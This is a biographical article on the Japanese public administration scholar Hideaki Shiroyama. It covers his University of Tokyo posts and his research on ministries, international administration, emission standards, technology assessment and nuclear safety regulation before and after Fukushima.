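# Hideaki Shiroyama: public administration scholar and researcher on technology governance

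## Education, university posts and the institutes he led

Hideaki Shiroyama (城山英明) is a Japanese political scientist and a professor of public administration at the University of Tokyo. He studies how Japanese ministries make policy, how governments and international organisations run common tasks across borders, and how societies manage technologies that bring both risks and benefits, including nuclear power, space technology and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Apart from visiting posts abroad, he has worked at the University of Tokyo since he graduated there in 1989. He has directed its Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI), served as dean of its Graduate School of Public Policy (GraSPP) and helped to lead its Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI).

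Public administration is the branch of political science that studies how governments build their organisations, how those organisations make decisions, and how officials carry the decisions out. Its scholars examine which division of a ministry drafts a rule, whom it has to consult, who controls the staff and the budget, and what happens to the rule once a local office has to apply it. Much of this concerns the policy process, the steps and people through which a problem becomes a government decision and then takes effect. The field is close to administrative law, which covers what an agency may legally do, but it mostly studies what agencies do in practice and why. The University of Tokyo teaches both subjects in its Graduate Schools for Law and Politics, so political scientists there commonly start with a law degree.

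### From a law degree to a professorship

Shiroyama took his bachelor's degree in law in 1989 and became a research associate, a junior academic post, in the Faculty of Law the same year. Both dates come from *SHIROYAMA Hideaki* (2023), a career list from the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), where he was a faculty fellow until the end of 2023. The bachelor's degree is the only one on the list, and his university profiles do not mention a doctorate.

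Shiroyama explains his choice of research themes in *俯瞰的視点で公共政策を考える* (roughly, "Thinking about public policy from a bird's-eye view"), a short piece on GraSPP's website. He decided to become a researcher at the end of the 1980s. He was already interested in international relations, and the end of the Cold War made a strong impression on him. But the practical side of international policy attracted him more, and he chose his themes because they dealt with concrete matters. He gives the example of trade friction between the United States and Japan, the long run of disputes over Japanese exports and American firms' access to the Japanese market. His approach was to study the ministries, companies and negotiators who have to settle such disputes item by item, rather than to treat the disputes as episodes in the history of an alliance.

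This account is retrospective, but his early publications support it. The list in GraSPP's *Hideaki Shiroyama*, an older staff profile, includes a 1998 study of environmental policy in APEC, the Pacific Rim forum for economic cooperation, which he wrote for a joint Japanese and American project on trade and the environment. A 1999 article deals with cleaner coal use in China and the politics of foreign aid. In 2001 he wrote about the effect of World Trade Organization rules on local government purchasing, and in 2007 about the harmonisation of environmental standards for cars between Japan, the United States and Europe. All four address a fairly narrow administrative problem in an international setting.

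He became an associate professor in the Graduate Schools for Law and Politics in 1994 and a full professor in 2006. From 1997 to 1999 he was a visiting scholar at MIT's Center for International Studies.

Some of the smaller dates are less certain. GraSPP lists him as a lecturer from 1992, between his posts as research associate and associate professor, but RIETI omits this step. The lectureship is probably real, since it fits the sequence and GraSPP's list is the more detailed of the two for those years, though GraSPP is the only source for it. The grant records of NII, Japan's National Institute of Informatics, give later dates throughout: research associate in the fiscal years 1994 and 1995, associate professor from 1996 and professor only from 2009. NII takes these titles from the paperwork of past research projects, which can easily show an old title after a promotion. RIETI, GraSPP and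 Tokyo Forum's *SHIROYAMA Hideaki*, a Japanese-language profile from a conference at the university, all date the associate professorship to 1994 and the professorship to 2006, and those are the dates to use. It is unclear when his parallel professorship at GraSPP began, as GraSPP gives 2006 and Tokyo Forum gives 2010.

His visiting professorship at Sciences Po, the Paris university that specialises in political science, also has two dates. The GraSPP profile gives 2001, while Tokyo Forum's *SHIROYAMA Hideaki* (2020) gives 2008 to 2009. He most likely went twice. The newest publication in the GraSPP profile is from 2007, which suggests that the profile was written before the later visit.

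Shiroyama was already organising other people's research by the time he became a full professor. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives' *Hideaki Shiroyama*, he chaired the planning committee of a programme for new work in the humanities and social sciences at the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public research funder, from 2003 to 2008. He was also president of the PI Forum, a non-profit organisation for consensus building, from 2006 to 2008. He had written a conference paper on a related subject in 2005, covering Japanese experiments in resolving public conflicts and the difficulty of making them permanent.

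### Director of PARI, 2010 to 2014

According to the Institute for Future Initiatives' *About IFI*, the university created PARI in 2008 as a research institute under the direct supervision of the president's office, and relaunched it in 2013 as a university-wide centre. Its task was to bring together the knowledge of specialists in different faculties, use it for policy research, and present the results to the public as possible courses of action. Its seven research areas included medicine and health, innovation policy, security studies, the place of universities in society, and the governance of risk and technology.

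Shiroyama directed PARI from 2010 to 2014, so the relaunch fell within his term. How far he shaped it is unclear, since it was the university that decided to turn an office under the president into a university-wide centre. Risk and technology governance was a PARI research area and had been one of his own subjects since at least 2007, when his book *Governance of Science and Technology* came out. He continued to publish through PARI after his term as director. In 2016 he, Yasushi Katsuma and Makiko Matsuo wrote a PARI policy brief recommending ways for the G7 governments to rebuild global health governance. The brief is a fair example of what the institute was for, since it is a short text in which academics advise governments on a problem that no single ministry is responsible for.

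### Dean of GraSPP, 2014 to 2016, and the teaching programmes

In 2014 Shiroyama moved from PARI to become dean of GraSPP, a post he held until 2016. He has held chairs in both GraSPP and the Graduate Schools for Law and Politics, which overlap in staff. The Graduate Schools for Law and Politics house the academic disciplines, while GraSPP is a professional school that prepares people for policy work, drawing on law, political science, economics and technical subjects.

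In the piece for GraSPP's website, Shiroyama says that practical policy work requires teams that cut across fields and across government, industry and universities, and that the school is a place to train for it. But he wants students to know which field is the base of their career, whether science, economics, law or politics, and to add other points of view to it. He welcomes students with work experience because they help a class draw practical lessons from theory, which tends to become abstract. He makes a similar case for students from other parts of Japan and from abroad.

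He applies the same reasoning to the school's new doctoral course. He sees the course as a place for people who find an interesting problem in their work and then build theoretical research on it, rather than as a way to produce more applied research. This view draws on his study of Japan's ministries, where he found that organisations reach decisions in different ways for reasons of their own, and that none of these ways is simply better than the rest. A future official therefore gains from learning how people elsewhere think and how they arrived at a decision.

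Shiroyama has been director of the Science, Technology, and Innovation Governance programme (STIG), an education programme on the boundary between technology and public policy. According to Tokyo Forum's *Shiroyama Hideaki*, he also coordinated the Graduate Program for Social Design and Management. His University of Tokyo staff page, *SHIROYAMA Hideaki*, lists STIG information sessions for students each spring and autumn, through at least 2025. The autumn session is held together with the first class of a required course. STIG also has a public seminar series, whose 112th session was a talk on data governance and sustainability. Other events on the page, not all of them STIG's, cover health technology assessment, activities on and around the Moon, the lessons of COVID-19, robots and avatars, and long-term risks to future generations.

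Shiroyama's range of subjects follows from how he defines science and technology governance, as the system by which experts, governments, associations and citizens manage the development and use of technology. This definition applies to satellites as well as medical tests. Alongside his teaching, he has run a research unit on science, technology and public policy at GraSPP, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hideaki Shiroyama*. He has also written about education for this kind of work, in a 2018 article with Roland Scholz and Masaru Yarime on global leadership for "social design" and how to teach it.

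### The Institute for Future Initiatives

In April 2019, the university merged PARI with the Integrated Research System for Sustainability Science (IR3S), established in 2005, to form IFI. IR3S had worked across disciplines on sustainability, founded the journal *Sustainability Science*, and supported Future Earth, a large international research project. PARI brought policy research and its practice of making recommendations, and both brought international networks.

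Shiroyama already worked on the subjects of both institutions when they merged. In 2011 he co-edited a textbook on sustainability science and contributed its chapter on technology governance. In 2012 he published an article in *Sustainability Science* on risk management that involves many kinds of knowledge and many participants.

The new Institute for Future Initiatives had a wider brief than PARI. Its founding announcement listed three tasks: to develop a vision of the future that looked centuries ahead, to do research towards that vision with partners outside the university, and to train people who could support the society it envisioned. The institute also supports the university's work on the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030. PARI's legacy is clearest in the institute's promise to make policy recommendations. It also shows in the research divisions,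 which were reorganised in April 2023 and reduced from seven to four. One of the four covers innovation and governance, and another covers global governance.

Published profiles conflict on Shiroyama's role at IFI. RIETI lists him as deputy director from 2019 to March 2021. The Tokyo Foundation, a policy research organisation, lists him as director in *Hideaki Shiroyama* (2024), a profile last updated in May of that year. H-UTokyo Lab's *Shiroyama Hideaki*, a university page, lists him as vice director.

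The published minutes of IFI's steering committee, which consists of the institute's own professors and colleagues from other faculties, help establish who led the institute because they name the committee's chair. Kiichi Fujiwara chaired the meeting on 26 July 2019 (IFI, *第４回未来ビジョン研究センター運営委員会 議事要旨*, 2019) and was also the institute's director, as the byline of his *Message from the Director* confirms. Shiroyama chaired the meeting on 14 April 2021, two weeks after his term as deputy ended (IFI, *令和３年度第１回未来ビジョン研究センター運営委員会 議事要旨*, 2021), and was still chair on 14 March 2022 (IFI, *令和３年度第１１回未来ビジョン研究センター運営委員会 議事要旨*, 2022). Kensuke Fukushi became director on 1 April 2023 (IFI, *Change of the Director / Reorganisation of Research Divisions*, 2023) and was chairing the committee in March 2024 (IFI, *令和５年度 第１１回未来ビジョン研究センター運営委員会 議事要旨*, 2024).

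Fujiwara and Fukushi both chaired the committee while they were director, so Shiroyama almost certainly became director in April 2021 and most likely stayed until Fukushi took over two years later. His second year is less certain because IFI did not name Fukushi's predecessor when it announced the change. The Tokyo Foundation's description was out of date by May 2024, but it supports the view that he had been director. The title of vice director on the laboratory page seems to date from before 2021.

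The minutes also show what the chair's work involved. In April 2021 the committee set up two panels to select teaching staff, approved two research appointments and accepted six items of research funding. In March 2022 it approved a new research unit and heard a report on the institute's cooperation with a United Nations industrial development project in eastern Congo. These decisions are routine, but deciding which units exist and who joins them gives the committee a good deal of influence over what the interdisciplinary institute studies.

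As of 2026, Shiroyama is a professor at GraSPP. The university's staff page lists public administration as his speciality and "policy process and organizations" as his research theme. He no longer belongs to IFI's leadership, but the Institute for Future Initiatives' *Organization* lists him as an ordinary member of its steering committee and as one of the professors from other parts of the university who hold a joint appointment there.

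## How ministries and international organisations work: his research on administration

Shiroyama spent the first part of his career studying two subjects at the same time, decision-making inside Japan's ministries and the management of common tasks across borders. His first monograph, on international administration, came out in 1997, and the first volume of his ministry study followed in 1999.

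### The study of the central ministries

In his piece for GraSPP's website, Shiroyama describes a project in which a team of researchers and working officials wrote case studies of 15 of Japan's then 17 ministries from 1996 to 2000. The team studied how each ministry made decisions and managed its personnel and budget. For him, then, the policy process includes how a ministry assigns staff and money to a problem, as well as how a proposal moves from draft to decision.

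Chuo University Press published the results in two volumes. GraSPP dates the first, *Chūō shōchō no seisaku keisei katei* ("Policy formation in the central ministries"), to 1999 and the sequel to 2002. Their subtitles translate roughly as "an anatomy of Japanese bureaucracy" and "persistence and change". Library records of the Chinese translations list Shiroyama, Kan Suzuki and Sukehiro Hosono as editors of the first volume, and Shiroyama and Hosono as editors of the second. Peking University Press published both translations in March 2014. The first volume opens with theory, followed by chapters on individual ministries and agencies, including the Science and Technology Agency, the Environment Agency and the ministries for posts, agriculture and education. Its timing adds to its value, because in January 2001 the government merged its ministries into a smaller number, and the Science and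 Technology Agency and the posts ministry ceased to exist as separate bodies.

The team's main finding was that reasoning varied widely among the ministries, although they stand within about one square kilometre in Kasumigaseki, Tokyo's government district. Shiroyama concluded that this variety can keep officials from understanding one another. He says the project was the first to show this explicitly, and he calls it, in a sense, a work of cultural anthropology. In his view, the ministries differ because each group of professionals built its procedures around its own tasks, background and concerns, so he refuses to rank them.

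The officials who took part in the research knew unwritten procedures that outsiders rarely see, but they also had some reason to present their own ministry's habits as sensible. This matters for the refusal to rank the ministries' procedures. A procedure may suit one ministry's work and not another's, but one can still ask whether a ministry does its own work well. Shiroyama asks that kind of question about the World Health Organization (WHO).

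### International administration

International administration is the day-to-day work of carrying out shared tasks across borders. International organisations share this work with national ministries, non-governmental organisations and companies. It differs from diplomacy and international law. In controlling infectious disease, for example, diplomats negotiate an agreement to report outbreaks, and international law determines what the agreement obliges each state to do. Administration is the work of the laboratory that identifies the disease, the national office that reports it and the WHO staff who check the report.

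Kiyoshi Yamaya and his co-author Mikami survey the field in *比較政策論と行政学* (2023, "Comparative policy studies and public administration"). They list its tools as rules, organisation, information, money and sometimes armed force, so law is one instrument among several. They also note that the neighbouring disciplines understand accountability differently. A lawyer may want careful and fair procedure where an aid manager wants speed, and these demands can conflict in practice.

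The closest legal field is international administrative law, which the international lawyer Sōji Yamamoto proposed in articles from 1969 and 1983. Yukio Okitsu writes in *行政法から見た国際行政法* ("International administrative law seen from administrative law") that scholars of domestic administrative law praised the idea but did little with it for decades. Research on international administration is also still not widespread in Japan, according to Yamaya and Mikami. The few examples they recommend include three works by Shiroyama: a handbook chapter from 1994, his 2007 book on aid and his 2013 textbook.

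The titles of Shiroyama's early work outline his approach. In 1996 he presented a paper in Korea called "Structure and Methods of International Administration". Its subtitle, as listed by GraSPP, mentions the functional approach, direct contact and NGOs "under Nonhierarchical Administration". "Nonhierarchical" refers to the basic difficulty that no one has the authority to settle a quarrel between sovereign states, as a minister or cabinet can between two offices of one government. A functional approach deals with this by organising cooperation around a task, such as shipping or health, instead of a territory. Direct contact means that specialists in different governments deal with one another without sending everything through their foreign ministries. His 1997 monograph, *Kokusai gyōsei no kōzō* ("The structure of international administration"), has almost the same title as the paper.

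*Kokusai gyōsei ron* ("International administration"), which Yuhikaku published in September 2013, turns this research into a 362-page textbook. In the National Diet Library's record, its publisher describes it as a systematic account of the ways in which many different actors deal with many different problems. The book starts with the characteristics and mechanisms of international administration and ways of looking at global governance. It then turns to organisations, beginning with single-function organisations and joint administration in wartime. The classic case of joint wartime administration is the Allies' sharing of merchant ships in the First World War. Officials on the joint committees also had authority in their own ministries, so they could carry out at home what they had agreed. Direct contact between officials was at its most effective here, though having a common enemy helped.

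Foreign aid is a harder case, because donors and recipients often want different things. Shiroyama wrote a book about it, *Kokusai enjo gyōsei* ("International aid administration"), which the University of Tokyo Press published in 2007. An aid project can involve the donor's foreign ministry and aid agency, a development bank, UN bodies and the recipient government. Yamaya and Mikami add that many projects are one-off, so the partners first have to build an organisation for each. Shiroyama approached aid from several of these positions. In the years around the book's publication, he also wrote about Japan's financial arrangements with international organisations, the effectiveness of environmental aid in East Asia, and decentralisation in Indonesia, Thailand and Korea.

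### Car standards in Japan, the United States and Europe

His most developed example is the harmonisation of environmental standards for cars, the subject of his 2007 article in *Pacific Review*. Harmonising standards means bringing different countries' rules close enough together that one design can satisfy them all. Shiroyama explains the logic in slides on car emission standards, beginning with the reasons a government may have for keeping its own rules.

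Physical conditions differ from place to place, and so do choices about trade-offs, where a measure against one risk increases another. Governments also react differently when the science is uncertain. Some follow the precautionary principle and act early to prevent possible serious harm, while others put off costly rules until they know more, which Shiroyama calls a no-regrets policy.

He sets these reasons against the interests of firms and regulators. A single standard gives car makers economies of scale, and it benefits them more the more markets they sell in. Auto Service World quotes Yoshihide Munekuni, then chairman of Honda and of Japan's car makers' association, as saying that different rules require different designs, which raise spending on tools and dies. Regulators can gain too, because a shared standard lets agencies with few staff divide the work and can strengthen the weakest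 rules. But firms and regulators also have a motive to keep national rules different, because a special national standard can serve as hidden protection against imports. Shiroyama mentions the alliance of "priests and smugglers", better known in English as Baptists and bootleggers, in which people who want a rule on principle support it alongside people who profit from it.

He concludes that public aims and company interests can be compatible. With one standard across a large market, a firm can spread the cost of cleaner technology over more cars and afford to invest more in it, so harmonisation need not lead to weaker standards.

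The process was uneven. In 1970 the United States proposed to cut exhaust emissions by 90 per cent. Japan modelled its rules on the American law and put them into force in 1975 and 1978, with a limit of 0.25 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. It acted partly because of photochemical smog and partly because of trade. In *EUにおける自動車関連環境規制の政策形成・実施過程*, an article on how the European Union makes and applies its environmental rules for cars, Shiroyama describes European standards as lax until the 1980s and sharply stricter from the 1990s.

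Cleaner exhaust also depends on cleaner fuel. Refiners first had to take the lead out of petrol and later to reduce its sulphur. Neither car makers nor refiners have much reason to act alone, because new engines won't sell if drivers cannot buy the fuel, and there is little demand for the fuel until engines need it. Shiroyama sees regulation as a guarantee that both will act. Their interests still differ, since car making is global and refining is partly local. Japan's refiners, for instance, depend on high-sulphur crude oil from the Middle East. Europe responded with the Auto-Oil Programme, in which both industries took part. Its official purpose was to find the most cost-effective mix of measures, but Shiroyama finds that it also settled how the two industries would share the burden.

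Shiroyama uses the phrase "depoliticizing strategy" in the subtitle of the 2007 article and attributes the strategy to industry. The phrase most likely means that car makers tried to take the standards out of trade disputes between governments and have engineers and regulators settle them directly as technical questions. Japanese firms had particular reason to want this after years of friction with the United States, when any unusual Japanese rule could look like a trade barrier. Such a strategy changes where political choices are made, but someone still has to decide how much pollution is acceptable and which industry pays. In the Auto-Oil Programme, part of that decision was made within a technical exercise.

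*Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* offers a simpler explanation of why the standards spread: competition for exports. A country adopts a strict standard because the countries that buy its cars have done so, or because rival exporters have. Japan's early rules fit both this account and Shiroyama's, since trade was one of Japan's motives. Export pressure explains less about fuel standards, because refiners sell mostly at home, and Shiroyama's attention to bargaining between industries explains more. Where the bargaining takes place also matters. The historical study *A 'Science' of Sovereignty?* describes a clash at the United Nations in the mid-1990s between European and American models of car regulation, while a transatlantic business lobby pushed for common rules. It also identifies China and India as the countries likely to decide what happens next, which limits how far a comparison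 of Japan, the United States and Europe can still explain the industry.

### Food safety as a comparison

Shiroyama extended the argument to food in a 2013 chapter on the "regulatory hybridization" of car and food safety. In the abstract of a talk on the same comparison, he again cites scientific uncertainty and risk trade-offs, and explains that local conditions matter because they change people's exposure to a risk. For example, if people in one country eat far more rice than people in another, the same limit on a contaminant in rice leaves them with a larger dose.

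He notes that companies, including food exporters as well as car makers, may accept even a strict standard if it is the only one they have to meet. Even so, his reasoning suggests that food rules should converge less readily, because diets vary greatly and many food producers sell only at home and gain little from a common standard. The United States and the European Union, for example, did not converge in their long dispute over genetically modified food, which he also discusses in his work on AI. His comparison covers the World Trade Organization, other intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental ones, since all of them help decide how much national difference remains.

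### Global health as a second test

Health is a harder test of these ideas, because an outbreak leaves little time for bargaining. Shiroyama edited a book on global health governance in 2020. He gives his fullest account of the mechanism in *多国間主義のレジリエンス* ("The resilience of multilateralism"), a chapter written during Donald Trump's first presidency.

Under the older international rules, governments had to report only yellow fever, cholera and plague. A 2005 revision extended the duty to any event that might become an international health emergency, including chemical and radiological ones, and allowed the WHO to act on unofficial information by asking a government to verify it. Much of that information comes from the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, whose members are research institutes and other technical bodies rather than states. In February 2003, China's central government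 was sharing little about the disease later named SARS, but the network already knew of an unusual outbreak in Guangdong through direct contact between specialists. On this basis, the WHO's director-general raised concerns with Beijing on 11 March, and by the end of the month China's health ministry had acknowledged the outbreak.

The WHO responded too late to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which killed more than 10,000 people. It did not declare an emergency until August, although Médecins Sans Frontières had warned of the danger from the start. Shiroyama attributes part of the delay to the affected countries, which lacked laboratories and trained staff and feared that their neighbours would cut off trade and travel. He attributes another part to the WHO's own structure, in which separate units handled health security and humanitarian emergencies and coordinated badly. The United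 Nations then set up a new emergency mission, which caused problems because it overlapped with existing bodies. His ministry study describes similar problems, but here he treats the division between offices as a fault to repair. In 2016 the WHO combined its work on health security and humanitarian emergencies in one programme.

He also insists that networks cannot replace capable states. By the original deadline at the end of 2012, only 42 of 192 countries reported that they could detect and respond to outbreaks as the revised rules required, and two years later the total had risen only to 63. Most of these were self-assessments, and countries scored lower in later reviews that included outside experts.

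Shiroyama was fairly optimistic that such cooperation could survive a hostile great power. He pointed to overlapping institutions, networks of experts and local governments, the habit of treating disease as a security threat, and the resistance of national legislatures. For 2018, the Trump administration requested about $7.9 billion for global health, but Congress provided about $10.8 billion. He found a similar pattern in climate policy, where American states and cities kept to their targets after Trump announced that the country would leave the Paris Agreement. Later events have most weakened his argument about legislatures. In 2025, in his second term, Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO and closed USAID, the agency that had run much of the health spending Congress had protected.

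## From administration to the governance of technology

Shiroyama came to study technology through environmental and safety rules. Officials who set limits on exhaust fumes or contaminants in rice rarely have the training to know what a given dose does to people or what an engine can achieve. They depend on toxicologists and engineers, and often on the firms they regulate. Anyone who studies how ministries make decisions therefore has to ask where officials get their knowledge.

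RIETI's list of Shiroyama's publications shows his shift from administration to the governance of technology. In a 2002 chapter on technology for environmental protection, he dealt with public policy, company strategy and citizens' action together. In 2006, he co-wrote an article on independence and public trust in nuclear safety regulation, using the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the case. In 2008, he wrote with Masaru Yarime and Yusuke Kuroki about the Japanese car industry's strategy for hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles.

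### Science and technology governance

His central concept, science and technology governance, dates from the 2007 book *Governance of Science and Technology*, and he repeats it at the start of his 2023 working paper for the Institute for Future Initiatives. It means the shared management of technology by experts, citizens, governments (from international organisations to local authorities) and associations (including professional societies and trade bodies). He argues that a society needs this to use technologies that have many applications and bring risks as well as benefits. The 2007 passage he cites has four authors, so the definition is not his alone.

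Governance in this sense is wider than both science policy, which deals with how a government funds and directs research, and regulation, in which an authority sets and enforces binding rules. In 2002, for example, a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating how high a tsunami might reach at a nuclear plant. The electricity industry supported the studies behind it, and every company with a nuclear plant used the method to plan voluntary protection. The method influenced how safe the plants were even though no ministry had made a rule.

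This definition is too broad to settle who has to act when a risk appears. Much of Shiroyama's work on particular technologies is about cases where someone knew of a problem but nobody had a duty to deal with it.

### Why technology assessment did not take root in Japan

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's possible social effects, meant to inform decisions before the technology is in wide use. The United States created a permanent body for it in 1972, the Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for Congress. In *Limits of Past Practices and Possible Future Institutionalization of TA in Japan* (2010), Shiroyama shows that a mission from the Japan Techno-Economics Society brought the term back to Japan in November 1969, before the American office existed.

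The Science and Technology Agency formed an expert committee in April 1971 and tried the method on pesticides, high-rise buildings and computer-aided intelligence. The pesticide study covered a broad range of social effects, but it was meant to develop the method, and the agency did not try to use the results in farm policy. In 1973 the agency turned to its own programmes. Its Planning Bureau feared resistance from the bureaus responsible for fields such as nuclear power and space, so five bureaus each assessed their own projects, and did so narrowly. The trade and industry ministry assessed its Sunshine Project, a programme for new energy sources, but had no procedure for using the report.

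A new wave, based on the Danish consensus conference, began around 2000, when the public was worried about food safety. In a consensus conference, a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and writes a report. A body under the agriculture ministry held one on genetically modified crops in 2000. The panel's report covered benefits, health, the environment, the structure of the industry and international relations, but the ministry responded only with a research programme to monitor the crops. Hokkaido prefecture held another conference while it was reviewing its ordinance on growing such crops, which gave the citizens a more direct way to influence a decision.

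Shiroyama offers three reasons why none of this became permanent. One is that politicians had little interest. In 1977 and 1978 an official lobbied members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, for an assessment office, without success. About 150 members from several parties formed a science policy association in 1994 and tried to submit a bill for such an office in 1995 and 1997, but the association dissolved in 2002 without getting one passed. Because the same group had played a large part in passing the Science and Technology Basic Law of 1995, Shiroyama infers that an assessment office mattered less to it in its bargaining with the bureaucracy.

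The early method was also a poor fit for politics. Assessors in the 1970s borrowed the idea of a "total system" from engineering and tried to measure everyone's values on one scale. Such a calculation leaves out concerns that are hard to quantify and the possibility that people see the problem itself differently.

His remaining reason is the missing link between assessment and decision, which he discusses as a question of "appropriate distance". Officials can ignore an assessment that is too far from policy, but if it is too close, the sponsor has a motive to narrow the questions. The agriculture ministry was paying for a conference whose outcome it could not predict, and it did not want the result to restrict its policy. This is the most useful part of his account because it explains why giving assessors more influence might not help. In *Activities without Institutionalization*, Shiroyama,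 Yoshizawa and colleagues draw the same lesson from a wider set of cases, including health care and energy.

In 2010 he saw four ways forward, which could coexist:

- an office in the Diet or the Cabinet Office
- a government fund that pays outside bodies to carry out assessments
- assessments by research organisations themselves
- an Asian centre

He was hopeful because the government that took power in September 2009 wanted to strengthen politicians against bureaucrats. That government fell in 2012 without creating an office. In *Technology assessment and TA-like activities in Japan*, Shiroyama and Matsuo (2024) still find no formal institution, but they see a "Third Generation" of assessment in networks of universities and other bodies. How much progress this is depends on how broadly one defines "TA-like activities".

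Shiroyama also advocated technology assessment. His 2010 article came out of a project funded by a public research institute. According to *Nanotechnology & TA in Japan* (Steeghs, 2011), the project aimed, among other things, to make recommendations for institutionalising technology assessment.

### Mapping how people see nanotechnology

The project's test case was nanotechnology, which involves making materials and devices at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, where familiar substances can change in strength, reactivity and electrical behaviour. In 2010 Shiroyama, Yoshinori Nakagawa, Kotaro Kuroda and Tatsujiro Suzuki published a study of nanotechnology's social implications in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. They used interviews and cognitive maps for problem structuring, a method meant for situations where it is too early to calculate a best answer because people still disagree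 about what the problem is.

A cognitive map is a diagram of one person's reasoning. The points are things the person mentions in an interview, and the arrows show what they believe causes what. Suppose a manufacturer says that unclear safety rules put buyers off, and that weak sales leave no money for safety tests, while a regulator says that rules have to wait for test data. A researcher who combines the two maps can see that these problems form a loop. Unlike the single scale of the 1970s, this approach keeps different views separate. But a map records beliefs that may be wrong, and the result depends heavily on whom the researchers interview.

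Steeghs, who separately conducted interviews in Japan for the Dutch Rathenau Instituut, found something close to this deadlock. Companies, researchers and officials recognised that nanomaterials might be unsafe, but they were waiting, and nobody was governing the risk. Most public effort went into addressing economic obstacles to innovation.

Shiroyama continued this line of research. RIETI lists a 2014 article on structuring public policy by analysing what the parties expect of one another, and a 2015 stakeholder analysis of recycling phosphorus from sewage.

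He gave the approach a more general form in a 2012 article in *Sustainability Science*, written with Yarime, Makiko Matsuo and three others. The article derives two requirements for managing risk from a review of the literature. The first, knowledge integration, means collecting information on a wide range of possible risks instead of only those that one discipline studies. The second, multi-actor governance, means arrangements that let the parties cooperate. The article applies both to an international scheme for reducing emissions from deforestation and to the management of phosphorus, an essential fertiliser. These cases show that the framework is usable, but they do not test whether meeting the two requirements improves results. The distinction is still helpful because a society can fail at either task separately, although according to Shiroyama, Japan failed at both at Fukushima.

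### Nuclear safety before and after Fukushima

Shiroyama gives this account in *Nuclear Safety Regulation in Japan and Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) and returned to the subject in a chapter of *Five Years After* (2016), a volume on Japan's response to the disaster. He divides the history before the accident into three periods. From 1957 to 1978, the Science and Technology Agency handled nearly all regulation. A radiation leak on the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* in 1974 damaged public trust, and in 1978 a new law divided responsibility for reactors among ministries by reactor type. The trade and industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear energy, took charge of power reactors. A new advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, checked the ministries' safety reviews.

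The third period began in 1999, when an accident at a fuel plant run by JCO killed two workers. The commission gained its own secretariat, and in 2001 the government created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) but placed it inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety in Japan*, an annex to the International Atomic Energy Agency's study of the Fukushima accident, uses the same three periods and credits them to Shiroyama.

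He then identifies two regulatory failures behind the accident of March 2011. One was poor communication between disciplines. The civil engineers' method of 2002 relied on records of past tsunamis. That August, a government earthquake committee led by scientists warned that earthquakes stronger than any on record were possible along the ocean plate boundary. Studies of sediment left by the Jōgan earthquake of 869 then led some experts to expect higher waves on the Fukushima coast. Tsunami researchers became less certain of their predictions, but nuclear engineers did not learn of this. When the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guide in 2006, it treated tsunamis as a side effect of earthquakes, although some members of the drafting committee wanted to give them more attention. In December 2010, NISA's own technical support body published a study showing that waves above a certain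 height would very often lead to a core melt, but the result did not reach NISA.

The other failure was reliance on voluntary effort by the power companies. Japan introduced measures for severe accidents in 1992 but left them to the operators, who kept earthquakes and other external events out of the risk calculations, both for technical reasons and because they worried about public acceptance near the plants. The regulator informally evaluated these measures as part of a safety review that operators carried out every ten years, and the scope slowly widened to include fires. After the revelation in 2002 that Tokyo Electric Power had hidden cracks in reactor parts, NISA tried to tighten control by making the ten-year review compulsory, but it lacked the expertise to judge the risk calculations and left that part voluntary. Its informal evaluation, which had put useful pressure on operators,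 ended, and the scope stopped widening.

Shiroyama does not conclude that official regulation would have worked better. He notes that the industry, not the regulator, supported the tsunami studies, and that power companies contacted the researchers working on the Jōgan earthquake. If the companies knew of the new research, his first explanation, poor communication, cannot fully explain why they acted too slowly. The Diet's investigation commission was harsher in 2012, blaming collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power.

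The September 2012 reform replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission that makes its own decisions. Japan had debated this form for decades. In 1976 a government committee rejected it, arguing that a commission with executive power would be part of the government and could no longer oversee it. The new authority also brought together work that had been scattered. Shiroyama counts about 1,700 people in 13 organisations before the reform, compared with some 3,000 in the American commission alone.

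He accepts that the reform basically met the need for independence and for integration, but he doubts that it cured the two failures. Other agencies still handle earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanoes, so a unified nuclear regulator can still miss what their experts know. The regulator also needs staff who understand reactors but do not come from the industry. The United States can recruit from its nuclear navy, while the Japanese research institutes that played a similar role have been shrinking. He proposes a career path for risk managers who gain experience in several fields. In 2016 he added that the roles of local governments and of industry self-regulation were still unsettled.

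Other assessments partly support him. In January 2016 an international review team praised the new authority's independence and openness but asked for stronger inspections and more competent staff. In *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, published by APLN, Katsuta and Suzuki call the guarantee of independence the most important structural reform. A ten-year review on the International House of Japan's website warns of a new "safety myth", in which operators complete the "homework" the regulator sets and lose the incentive to improve safety beyond it. This is the same problem as in 2002, although the regulator is now much stricter.

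### His advisory roles and his independence

Shiroyama has also advised the kind of bodies he studies. According to his Tokyo Foundation profile, he has served on government advisory councils on nuclear safety, consumer safety and space policy. His Institute for Future Initiatives profile adds food safety and fire protection. Neither profile names the councils or gives dates, so they are weaker evidence than an official membership list. In July 2011, a month before the cabinet adopted its first plan for a new regulator, he gave a presentation on future nuclear safety regulation to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission.

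The World Economic Forum lists Shiroyama, without a date, as a councillor of the Nuclear Waste Management Organization of Japan, which is responsible for burying high-level nuclear waste and which power companies fund through fees. This role matters most for his independence. The organization does not run or regulate reactors, and his chapters criticise both operators and regulators, but the connection is relevant because he argues that nuclear expertise should be independent of the operators. His 2013 chapter on how Japan makes space policy, which uses the Quasi-Zenith navigation satellites as its example, raises a milder version of the same question.

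### *Science, Technology and Politics*

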